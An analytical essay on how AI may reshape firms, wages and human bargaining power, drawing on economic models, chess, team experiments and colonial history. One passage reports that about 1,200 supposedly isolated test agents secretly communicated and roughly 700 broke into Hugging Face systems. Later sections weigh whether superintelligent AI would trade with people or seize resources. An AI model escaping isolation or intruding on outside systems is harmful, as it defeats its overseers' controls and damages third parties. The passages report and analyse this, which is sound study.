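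In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply that AI can record and centralise much of what Hayek thought had to stay local. A shopkeeper may know which customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart can work this out from its sales records. AI can also learn experts' rules of thumb from transcripts of their conversations. Even if all this information had reached Hayek's planner in time, no human mind could have used it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to ease this limit too, because a model can already take in hundreds or even thousands of pages at once.

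Their model compares two ways of running a chain of cafés. If only the local manager can have the local knowledge, it is best for her to own the café, because she then has more to gain from learning what the neighbourhood likes. Once headquarters can record that knowledge, it may be better for headquarters to own everything and coordinate the cafés. A sufficient condition for this is

g > (N/K) × (1 + f × (N + 1)/(N − 1))

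There are N cafés, and headquarters can process information from K of them. Headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort by g when it coordinates her café with the others. Without headquarters, she could get a share f of the value her effort has when uncoordinated.

Suppose a chain has 100 cafés and f is one half. If headquarters can process information from only 20 of them, coordination has to make the managers' effort about 7.6 times as valuable before central ownership is certain to be better. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, about 1.5 times is enough.

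Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of this shift in American retailing. In the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan," said Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Independent shops' share of retail sales and jobs fell from about a half to a third between 1977 and 2007. Computers are probably only part of the explanation, since cheap imports and cheaper transport could also have helped the chains. But these examples show how complexity can move inside a firm while people keep their jobs. The cookie shops still had managers, but they made fewer decisions.

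#### What resists recording

People can do some things without being able to explain how, such as reading a stranger's expression or throwing a curve ball. A machine may still be able to learn this *tacit* knowledge from recordings, as with Wong's teacher. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also point to rare cases, such as an unusual disease that a radiologist may recognise but that rarely appears in a model's training data. They expect both human advantages to shrink as AI collects more data and learns from fewer examples.

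Another difficulty is that people's preferences keep changing. *Where Does Intelligence Reside?* describes a constant supply of new prices and product information as tastes and technology change. A perfect record of what everyone bought last year would not show what they will want after trying something new. Any system meant to satisfy people will therefore keep needing new information from them.

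However, people give away most of this information whenever they shop or search online, so it adds little to their incomes. It is also valuable only to someone who wants to please them or sell to them. A company with human customers has to keep finding out what they like, but an AI system that neither cared about people nor sold them anything could ignore their tastes.

Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to those on the spot may still hold without helping humans, because those on the spot could be machines. A signal from Earth takes minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to make some decisions for itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that for this sort of reason, even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some decisions to local systems.

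### Firms made of copies

Whether AI work ends up inside one giant firm or spread over many depends on how well AI systems work together. Imas and Koh, economists at Google DeepMind, and Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, build their model around this. They distinguish *competence*, skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from *coordination*, the ability to work well with others.

Imas and colleagues imagine an economy with six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers the reverse. Every product needs both skills, and a weakness in either lowers overall competence. Under the formula Imas and colleagues use, a coder working alone has a competence of only 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. An AI model that scored 4 at both skills would therefore beat every person tested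 individually but lose to a mixed team, which could offer what Imas and colleagues call "mosaic intelligence". Copies of that model can't form a mosaic because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese news report on this work, describes how the team tested the idea by giving 100 people questions in six fields, including mathematics, science and economics. Pairs with complementary strengths did 32 per cent better than random pairs. Scores in one field hardly predicted scores in another, which is surprising because psychologists usually find that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Even if the result holds up, AI companies could create their own mosaics by training models with different strengths.

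#### The coordination threshold

Firms in the model face the same trade-off as Becker and Murphy's teams. In the example, output per worker is highest when the number of workers is

best size = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1

where c is the firm's average coordination score.

| Average coordination, c | Best size of firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| above 1 | no limit |

This formula doesn't include competence, so more skilful AI makes a firm more productive without making it worth expanding. But once AI's coordination score passes 1, every extra copy raises the output of all the others, and a single AI firm can take over a large market. This would undermine the arrangement Foresight hopes for, in which every party is small compared with the rest. Firms might later go back to employing fewer AI agents, because each would produce so much that a few could meet all the demand.

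The effect on pay starts much earlier. A copy of the AI model costs 1 unit to run, and a person will not work for less than 0.25.

| AI's abilities | Pay of coders and writers | Pay of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| About as good as the average person at tasks and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at tasks, but no better at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

When AI reaches the average human level, all fourteen people keep their jobs, but the coders and writers lose 30 per cent of their pay because anyone can run more copies of a competent worker. When AI becomes better than everyone at the tasks, the coordinators earn the most, even though they would come last in any test of individual skill.

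In the model, a firm that employs both people and AI values a human worker by comparing her with a copy of the AI. It starts with what the copy costs, adds value for each skill at which she is better, and subtracts value for each at which she is worse. Suppose a copy costs 1, her weaker task skills subtract 0.4, and her better coordination adds 1. The firm would pay her up to 1.6. If AI then learned to coordinate as well as she does, her value would drop to 0.6.

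Once AI's coordination score passes 1, some coordinators lose their jobs. If it also outperforms everyone at coding and writing, all of them do. Coders and writers still find work in a small market, where they are cheap enough to compete, but this depends on people working for a quarter of what a copy of the AI costs. Imas and colleagues prove that if AI is better than any mix of people at both tasks and coordination, and costs no more than the lowest wage people will accept, firms use only machines. They don't examine what happens to jobs if AI keeps improving after that, and they stress that their scenarios are not forecasts.

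#### Gradual and sudden losses

In another version of the example, people will not work for less than 1 unit, which is what a copy costs. If people and AI work in the same firm and AI slowly gets better at the tasks, the firm gradually replaces its coders and writers. But if they work in separate firms and AI slowly gets better at coordination, all twelve people keep their jobs until AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85. AI firms then become cheaper, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. A long period of stable employment is therefore weak evidence that people's jobs are safe. In a post about the research, Imas expects AI to affect wages before it affects employment.

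Current AI agents still seem well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that ten times as many agents produce only three to five times as much output, though these estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. In one set of tests, teams of AI agents failed at 41 to 87 per cent of their tasks, often because they lost information when passing work on or didn't check it properly. Imas and colleagues also cite a finding that start-ups built around AI employ 25 per cent fewer people than similar firms founded at the same time. This fits their prediction that firms will shrink while AI is skilful but poor at coordination.

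They also count a July 2026 incident as a failure of coordination. OpenAI was testing about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents on cybersecurity tasks when the agents found a way to communicate. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, many based on a shared misunderstanding of how the test was scored, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was a failure of teamwork on the tasks OpenAI had set, but hundreds of agents worked together without a human coordinator, so AI agents' ability to coordinate may be developing faster than their results on assigned tasks suggest.

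## How much do AI systems still need people?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no human coordinator, but people had made their chips, wired their data centres and set the test they were taking. The *independence of AI* is the share of its full output that an AI system could produce without human contribution. Independence can be far lower than the share of the work that AI does. Suppose AI does 95 of the 100 tasks in a factory. Without people, the factory would lose little output if the other five tasks are extras, such as painting the finished product, but it would eventually stop if one of them is repairing the power supply.

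A factory could depend completely on human labour while employing almost nobody, because one electrician may be enough to keep it running. Evidence that AI needs some people therefore doesn't show that it needs most people.

### Freestyle chess

In freestyle chess, players can use any help they like, including computers. Garry Kasparov proposed the idea after losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, when he was world champion, and he played the first such match in León, Spain, in 1998. In eight online tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of humans and computers could compete against computers playing alone.

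Two American amateurs won the first freestyle chess tournament, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Some of the grandmasters had ratings about 1,000 points higher than theirs. Without computers, a player that far behind can expect to score about one point in 300 games. The amateurs used three ordinary computers and four chess programs to beat a grandmaster, his strong colleague and their computers in the final. The powerful Hydra chess machines had failed to qualify. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reported that the only machine still playing without human help was no match for a grandmaster with a weaker computer.

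In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, used a later program to grade the moves in these tournaments. He compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with about as many by computers alone from the same years. Freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the program's preferred moves. They did slightly worse than the computers on measures of how serious the mistakes were. Human help probably made a difference, but perhaps not a large one.

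In *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), the economist Tyler Cowen listed what people contributed when they worked with programs in freestyle chess. They could notice where two programs disagreed and have both look more closely, decide when a move deserved more time, and set traps for an opponent's program. As the programs improved, it got harder to gain from timing or traps. Disagreements between programs could still be useful, but people often had to look deeper to find serious ones. By 2013, some players thought that people no longer added anything in 90-minute games, though they still helped when each move could take a day. In 2017 a program won a large freestyle tournament, and the best mixed team came third.

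That left correspondence chess, in which players may think for days and use any program they want. Apart from a few forfeits and an apparent slip in entering a move, the world championship final of 2020–22 had one decisive result in the other 120 games, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022). The next final ended in August 2025 with ten players sharing the title. It had 126 draws, and its only ten wins came because a player died, according to Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

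Edwards (2023), who won the earlier final, denies that anyone could draw these games by running a program on a laptop. He says that a program may rate a good sacrifice correctly only after someone forces it to analyse the consequences, which takes an enormous amount of human time. A commenter in *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* points out that elite players also draw many of their games without being equally good. As a better test, the commenter suggests matching Edwards and his computers against an unmodified program operated by a novice. The finals can't make this comparison, because every player has both a program and experience.

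There is fairly good evidence that human help stopped mattering in ordinary freestyle chess games between about 2008 and 2017, but the evidence for correspondence chess is weaker. Chess may be a special case because perfect play probably leads to a draw, so once programs are nearly perfect, nobody has much left to add. Engineering and medicine have no such limit, but that also leaves AI more room to get ahead of people. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards expects other fields to follow soon if programs make correspondence chess irrelevant.

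### People and AI as a team

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, teams of people and AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people working with AI 69 per cent and people alone 55 per cent. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) attributes cases where teams do worse than AI alone to people misjudging when to trust the AI. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, AI alone 73 per cent and the team 90 per cent. This difference was typical. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that teaming up raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations when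 the people were better than the AI, and lowered it by 0.54 when the AI was better. Teams tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the experiments from 2022–23, taken separately, showed no overall gain or loss from teaming up.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text and code or makes images. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier study.

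| Average difference, in standard deviations | 2024, mostly older AI | 2026, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of −0.35 means the average team would rank about 36th from the bottom among 100 results from the better party working alone. The new figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.52 to −0.18, so the second row isn't evidence that teams are getting worse.

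The true gap may also be smaller. Only 54 experiments tested AI alone, and leaving out the most unusual of them reduces the loss to 0.20. Choosing the better solo performer after seeing the results also gives that performer credit for good luck. With 50 results in each group and no real differences, this choice would make the team look about 0.08 standard deviations worse. On the other hand, Vaccaro and colleagues included only peer-reviewed papers. These take a long time to appear, so the newest AI systems, which people would find hardest to improve on, are largely missing.

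Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the argument that specialisation will keep humans and AI cooperating, although the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways. Results varied a lot around the averages, and some teams clearly beat both people and AI working alone. AI that is better than people on average can still benefit from human help, but only if someone knows where it goes wrong.

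Even creative work doesn't always benefit from a team. Fortune (2025) describes a study by business professors at New York University and Emory University that compared beauty advertisements made by human experts, by experts with AI editing afterwards, and entirely by AI. The ads made entirely by AI did best, and AI editing did little to improve the experts' ads. Similarly, at Procter & Gamble, adding a second person did little to improve the average proposal from someone who already had AI.

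### Paid work

In most of these experiments, people did a short task that somebody had already defined. A job also involves finding out what needs doing and dealing with whatever goes wrong, so employers may need people for longer than the experiments suggest.

The most careful evidence on this comes from Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that chatbots had barely changed pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The results, quoted by Noahpinion, rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent on either. This also holds for whole workplaces, which matters because a firm can cut jobs by hiring fewer people, without dismissing anyone. Workers who used chatbots did tend to move into better-paid occupations, but too few moved to affect average pay.

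These figures are for late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's launch, when AI mostly answered questions and could rarely carry out a long task. The study is strong evidence that employers still needed their staff then, but it provides little evidence about how the agents of 2026 will affect employment. Noahpinion also cites more recent surveys, in which American finance chiefs and European firms reported losing few or no jobs to AI so far.

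Other tests measure how much paid work AI can complete without help. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the *Remote Labor Index*, which gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as animations, floor plans and data displays. Half of the projects had taken a freelancer more than about 11 hours. The best agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept.

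A month earlier, OpenAI had published *GDPval*, a set of shorter tasks from 44 occupations, with clear instructions and all the necessary files. In blind comparisons, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in just under half of cases. By December, OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for a newer model. The difference between the two tests suggests that clients then needed people mainly to turn a loose request into clear tasks and to put the pieces together. AI has improved a great deal since, so the 2.5 per cent is useful as a baseline for measuring progress but doesn't show what agents can do now.

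As AI takes over more steps, the amount of human work can fall suddenly. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains this with a model by Demirer and colleagues, in which a person has to check AI's work only at the end of each unbroken run of steps done by AI. Suppose a job has ten steps and AI can do all of them except the fifth. A person checks the result of the first four, does the fifth and checks the result of the last five, which makes three pieces of work. If AI learns to do the fifth step, the human work falls from three pieces to one, the final check.

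A firm might change little for years while AI learned scattered steps of its work, then reorganise quickly once AI could do those steps in an unbroken sequence. This is another reason not to treat stable employment as strong evidence that firms will keep needing people. The final check may not require many people either. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect workers to become managers of teams of AI agents, and if each manager can supervise twenty agents, the firm needs far fewer people unless it finds much more for the agents to do.

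### AI research

Anthropic reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the research would continue if the staff left. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind these figures, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them.

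If the share of work that Claude leads kept growing by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% by early 2028. But six months is far too short a period to support that projection. The first quarter of the work may have been the easiest to hand over, and the last tenth may be much harder than the rest.

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that people still had to intervene in over half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. If the interventions were necessary, fewer than half of those successes would have happened without people. But the figure doesn't measure how much help each task needed. If an agent worked for six hours and needed fifteen minutes of someone's time, one person could support 24 agents.

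Three researchers used AI agents to produce *AutoAnalysis*, a review that would conventionally have needed many more hours of human reading. The agents went through 15,495 records, picked out 2,403 papers to examine in full and extracted the figures from the 420 that qualified. A model from a different company checked samples of the work and agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions about which records to keep. The project still needed people to choose the question, write the rules, review 30 papers at each stage and take responsibility for the conclusions. Vaccaro and colleagues call their own checks small and want larger independent ones, because errors at an early stage affect everything that follows.

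### Chips, power and repairs

AI most clearly depends on people for the physical work that keeps it running. Robots already carry silicon wafers around modern chip factories, but people install the machines, work out why a batch has failed and repair what breaks. The largest machine for printing circuits, made by the Dutch company ASML, arrives in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers take around six months to assemble it. ASML's suppliers have skills that nobody has fully written down, so an AI system could not learn all of them by reading.

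Supplying electricity also takes a lot of manual work. Manufacturers build large transformers to order and wind much of the copper by hand, and repair crews have to reach broken lines after a storm. Building data centres takes even more people. About 6,000 people a day were working on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in autumn 2025, though running it will take far fewer.

Software can already handle many breakdowns. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Only three needed much human effort. Software can work around a dead chip, but a technician still has to replace it.

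If all human work stopped, AI would lose some of these inputs much sooner than others. A data centre that lost 10 per cent of its chips each year, with no replacements, would still have 59 per cent after five years and 35 per cent after ten. But it could lose electricity within days if nobody repaired the grid or delivered fuel, so electricians and gas workers could put pressure on an AI system much faster than chipmakers could.

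This dependence doesn't extend to most of humanity. Suppose, generously, that mining, chipmaking, power and construction for AI needed 100 million people, and that another 100 million were needed to feed, house and provide medical care for them. That would be about 6 per cent of the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. AI could depend on human labour to run without needing the other 94 per cent of workers.

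#### Could robots take over?

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could direct human workers well enough to raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Manual workers might be in great demand during this stage, even if AI had taken over most office work. Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to replace these workers later, and think robot factories could copy themselves about once a year using present-day physical technology.

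The world has nearly 5 million industrial robots, but most repeat a few movements in a fixed place. If 5 million robots could do any manual job and their number doubled every year, there would be more than 100 million within five years. The hard part is getting the first 5 million robots with that ability. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot company iRobot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are training robots largely on video, whereas a human hand relies on about 17,000 touch sensors. A robot trained on videos of thousands of electricians may still be unable to recognise a loose connection by touch.

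Brooks makes a good case that present methods will disappoint, but even if he is right, AI could still help design better sensors. Davidson and Hadshar's estimate assumes that AI has already automated all mental work and that mines, suppliers and building permits can keep up. AI still depends almost entirely on people for its physical supply. That dependence will probably last longer than its dependence on programmers, but nobody can yet say with confidence whether it will last ten years or fifty.

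### Will joint work last?

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that AI will greatly amplify what people can do. He thinks it could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but that it will spread the way earlier technologies did. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, because the motor was only one part of what had to change. For the same reason, Narayanan says, no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. He expects jobs to change radically and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI.

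*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) uses a model to show how better AI could make some human skills more valuable. In the model, a designer keeps improving a product until she can't spot anything else to improve. If her chance of spotting each next improvement is γ, she makes γ/(1 − γ) improvements on average. If an AI tool then raises the value of each improvement from 1 to 2, any given increase in γ is worth twice as much.

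| Chance of spotting the next improvement | Average number of improvements | Total value without the tool | Total value with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The tool is worth four times as much to the designer with better judgement. Experience with AI coding tools offers some support for this. Fortune quotes the head of Cursor, which sells such a tool, as saying that a University of Chicago study often found the largest benefits among the most experienced engineers.

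But if an AI system could spot the next improvement 90 per cent of the time, it would make nine improvements on its own. The designer would then be useful only if she noticed things it missed. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that generative AI already supplies some judgement.

Joint work might also last because people insist on it. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) want developers to train AI specifically to do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They think this is safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself. Narayanan likewise urges AI researchers to set clear boundaries instead of accepting that AI will do much of their work. But if leaving people out became faster and cheaper, laboratories that kept to such boundaries would fall behind unless governments or agreements held everyone to them.

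Narayanan makes an exception for a sharp break with the past, such as AI starting to build much better AI without people, though he isn't very worried about it. Anthropic's index is meant to measure progress toward that point, and its latest figures make the exception harder to dismiss than it was a year ago. The experiments on teams also pose a problem for his view, because they suggest that when an AI system outperforms people, adding them often makes the results worse. Slow adoption would delay the consequences of that finding but wouldn't change it.

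In his 2013 post, Cowen imagined someone who trains to help a program read medical scans. For thirteen years she adds value by catching its mistakes, but each year it takes her longer to find one, until she no longer adds anything. Hospitals that were slow to change might keep employing her at the same pay for years afterward.

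## Has mutual gain stopped stronger parties from taking what they want?

A hospital that no longer needs an employee can stop paying her, but it can't take her house. Ricardo's argument assumes this kind of protection. The fifth premise of the hopeful argument, that trading with humans beats taking what they have, therefore needs separate support. History is the obvious place to look, because many strong groups could have gained from weaker ones by either trading with them or robbing them.

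### The price of sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, made the objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He imagines superintelligences that surround the Sun with a shell to capture its energy. Leaving a hole so that Earth still gets daylight would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of that energy. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but he doesn't give it to everyone who wants it.

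To buy sunlight from superintelligences, people would have to use it to make something the superintelligences valued more than anything they could make with it themselves. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could do this. The arithmetic of comparative advantage also assumes that both parties go on existing whatever happens. To show why that assumption matters, he gives the examples of working horses and of Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land they lived on.

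Yudkowsky's logic is sound, but he leaves out the losses an AI system could suffer by taking what it wants. Human resistance might hardly affect an AI system able to enclose the Sun, but it would certainly affect one that still relied on human electricians. An AI system that cared about people even slightly could also keep them alive by giving up very little sunlight, as Yudkowsky accepts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

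The usual reply to objections like Yudkowsky's is that conflict destroys value. The political scientist James Fearon set out the reasoning in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Suppose two countries claim territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war for it, and each would lose 20 by fighting. Each can expect 30 from war, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gave each of them more than 30. Fearon argued that wars happen anyway partly because countries bluff about their strength or misjudge it. Another reason is that a country growing stronger can't make a binding promise not to demand more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

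This is a good reason to expect a bargain, but not to expect the stronger side to be generous. If the stronger side is certain to win but would lose 2 units by fighting, it will give up at most 2 units to avoid a fight. The weaker side's *leverage*, its ability to withhold something the other side needs or to harm it, is then worth only 2 units, however much the weaker side stands to lose.

### Raid or trade

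*Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) applied similar reasoning to Native Americans and white settlers. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary, the paper adapted a model of legal disputes. Going to court is expensive, so most people settle unless they disagree strongly about who would win.

In a simplified version, a piece of land is worth 100 both to the tribe that owns it and to the settlers who want it. The settlers think they have a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight, while the tribe thinks the settlers' chance is 50 per cent. If fighting costs each side 30, the settlers expect to gain 70 − 30 = 40 by fighting, so they would rather pay up to 60 for the land than fight. The tribe expects 50 − 30 = 20 from fighting, so it would accept any price above 20.

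| Situation | Least the tribe would accept | Most the settlers would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting costs each side 30 | 20 | 60 | Sale |
| An army fights for the settlers, whose own cost falls to 5 | 20 | 35 | Sale, probably at a lower price |
| The land's value also doubles to 200 | 70 | 65 | War |

In general, they fight if

(s − t) × V > C

where s is the settlers' estimate of their chance of winning, t is the tribe's estimate of the settlers' chance, V is the value of the land and C is the total cost of fighting to both sides. Valuable land makes war more likely because more depends on who is right about the odds.

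The second row matters as much as the third. When fighting gets easier for one side, the other side loses out even if no fighting occurs. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the American government used its military strength to reduce the prices it paid for Indian land. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) makes the broader objection that dealings short of war were often coercive too. A treaty is therefore weak evidence that a trade was fair.

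Even so, the balance shifted sharply from treaties to battles over time. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose steeply while treaty-making stopped.

#### Why trade gave way to war

In its early years, the United States had little money and no standing army, and feared that the tribes might side with a European power. Carlos, Feir and Redish (2022) write in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that by 1790 the government had decided it was cheaper to buy land than to seize it. Thomas Jefferson, then secretary of state, complained in 1792 that a few intruders on Indian land could cost other Americans "a thousand times their value in taxes" by starting a war. He thought it would be cheaper,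 and more just, to send troops against the intruders.

Anderson and McChesney emphasise the later shift from local militias to a standing army. Settlers who had to do their own fighting had good reason to negotiate. A professional army moved the danger to soldiers and the expense to taxpayers, and it gave officers who wanted promotion an interest in war. Accounts of their argument disagree about the date. Reason puts the shift at the Mexican War of the 1840s, while Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* puts it in 1865. A shift in 1865 can't explain why battles had begun to outnumber treaties before then.

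Del Angel, Hess and Weidenmier (2022), in *European Recessions and Native American Conflict*, tested several explanations for conflicts between 1869 and 1890. They found no significant effect of the army's size, but immigration combined with access to railways raised the probability of conflict by about 46 per cent. To test whether immigration was a cause, they used immigration that followed recessions in Europe, because those recessions had nothing to do with events on the Plains. A standing army existed throughout those years, so the study can compare a larger army with a smaller one but can't test what happened when an army replaced militias.

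Demand for land also mattered. Carlos and colleagues found that even a small settler population in a county made the neighbouring tribe more likely to lose land. A law of 1790 allowed only the federal government to buy Indian land, so settlers didn't bid against one another and push up the price, as buyers do in an ordinary market. As settlers arrived, the language of the treaties became harsher.

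Whether Indigenous people in the United States were forced west depended heavily on how much others wanted their land. The Cherokee in Georgia were productive farmers who grew more than they needed. Their farming made the land valuable, and it became more valuable when prospectors found gold there. In the 1830s the army marched them to what is now Oklahoma. In Michigan, where farmland was in less demand, only 651 of roughly 8,000 Indigenous people moved west. The Cherokee had at least as much to offer a trading partner as the people in Michigan did, but they also had more to steal.

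Agreements gave little protection once the balance of power had shifted. In 1851, more than 100 Indigenous nations in California signed treaties that gave up about 66.5 million acres and kept 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them secret, and the nations lost the land without compensation. One senator said that some of the reserved land contained minerals, and that once it became profitable to dig there, "the whole Army of the United States could not expel the intruders".

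### Two centuries of furs

The fur trade around Hudson Bay, in what is now northern Canada, went much better for a long time. Under a royal charter of 1670, the Hudson's Bay Company claimed the land as well as the trade. But it wanted beaver pelts and had only a few dozen men at a typical post, so it relied on Cree and other hunters. They trapped the beaver, prepared the skins, carried them hundreds of miles by canoe and often supplied the post with food, in return for kettles, guns and cloth. If the company had robbed them of one season's furs, they would not have brought more the next.

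The hunters could also sell to the French. In *Commerce by a Frozen Sea* (2010), Ann Carlos and Frank Lewis found that the company paid more for furs when French traders were competing for them. A second buyer gave the hunters a better *outside option*, which is what a party gets if it makes no deal. Tribes selling land in the United States had no second buyer.

In 1870 the company's territory passed to Canada, which wanted the southern prairies for farmers and a railway. Canada signed the first of a series of treaties there in 1871, and by the mid-1880s most of the prairie nations were living on reserves. The company still wanted to trade, but Canada had different aims, and the company's two hundred years of profitable trade did not stop Canada from pursuing them.

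Trade itself could also weaken the weaker party. Richard White's *The Roots of Dependency* traces how the Choctaws, Pawnees and Navajos became economically dependent, according to American Heritage. In an 1803 letter, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Indians run up debts at government trading posts, since people who couldn't pay would agree to "lop them off by a cession of lands". Two years later the Choctaws sold some four million acres, and most of the money went straight to the merchants they owed.

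*The Indian and the Fur Trade* points out that the fur trade varied a great deal between times and places. In the Aleutian Islands off Alaska, eighteenth-century Russian traders wanted sea otters, which the Aleuts hunted from kayaks with a skill the Russians couldn't match. The Russians took hostages and forced the Aleut men to hunt. The traders needed the Aleuts at least as much as the Hudson's Bay Company needed the Cree, but the Aleuts lived on islands, with nobody else to sell to and nowhere to go.

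### Trade between countries

Thinkers have hoped since at least the eighteenth century that commerce would bring peace. Norman Angell's *The Great Illusion* (1910), the best-known modern version of this idea, argued that conquest could no longer pay because modern wealth depends on credit and trade, which conquest would disrupt. Four years later, Britain and Germany went to war although each was among the other's best customers. Angell had claimed only that such a war would be ruinous, and it was. But Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that a ruthless occupier could extract a great deal from an industrial economy, as Nazi Germany did in western Europe.

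*Make Trade Not War?* (2008), by Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig, examined military conflicts between 1950 and 2000 and found that the pattern of trade matters as well as the amount. Two countries that traded heavily with each other were less likely to fight, because both would lose the trade. But countries that were more open to trade with the rest of the world were more likely to fight any particular partner. A country with ten oil suppliers can do without one of them, so it has less to lose from a war with a supplier than a country that buys all its oil from one neighbour. Most wars happen between countries that are close to each other, and for these countries the two effects worked against each other, so more trade did not reliably make war less likely.

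Dale Copeland, a political scientist, argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that leaders care more about the trade they expect than the trade they have. On his account, a country that depends heavily on trade is peaceful while it expects the trade to continue, but becomes dangerous when it expects to lose it. In 1941, Japan bought most of its oil from the United States. When Washington cut off the supply that summer, Japan's dependence became a reason to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies and to attack the American fleet that might have intervened.

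Copeland's evidence comes largely from historical cases, and it is easy to find gloomy expectations in the papers of leaders who went to war. But his argument explains why a country sometimes attacks a partner it depends on, which figures for current trade cannot explain.

### When being needed is the danger

Forced labour like the Aleuts' was common through much of history. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky treat force as something an employer can buy. It lets the employer pay less by making the worker's alternatives to the job worse.

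Suppose a worker produces 10 for a landowner and could earn 6 elsewhere. To hire her, he must pay 6, which leaves him 4. But if he can spend 2 on guards and so reduce what she could get by leaving to 1, he can pay her 1 and keep 7. He prefers this because he gains 3, even though she loses 5 and the two of them are poorer in total. If a nearby town shelters runaways, so that guarding her costs 6 instead, coercion would leave him only 3 and he does better to pay her the full 6.

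A shortage of workers can help or harm them. It raises the price of what they produce, which gives employers more reason to force them to work hard, but it also improves their alternatives, which makes coercion less attractive. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the outcome depends on which effect is larger. This may help explain why, after the Black Death killed a large part of Europe's population, serfdom faded in much of the west, where towns offered an escape, but later tightened in much of the east.

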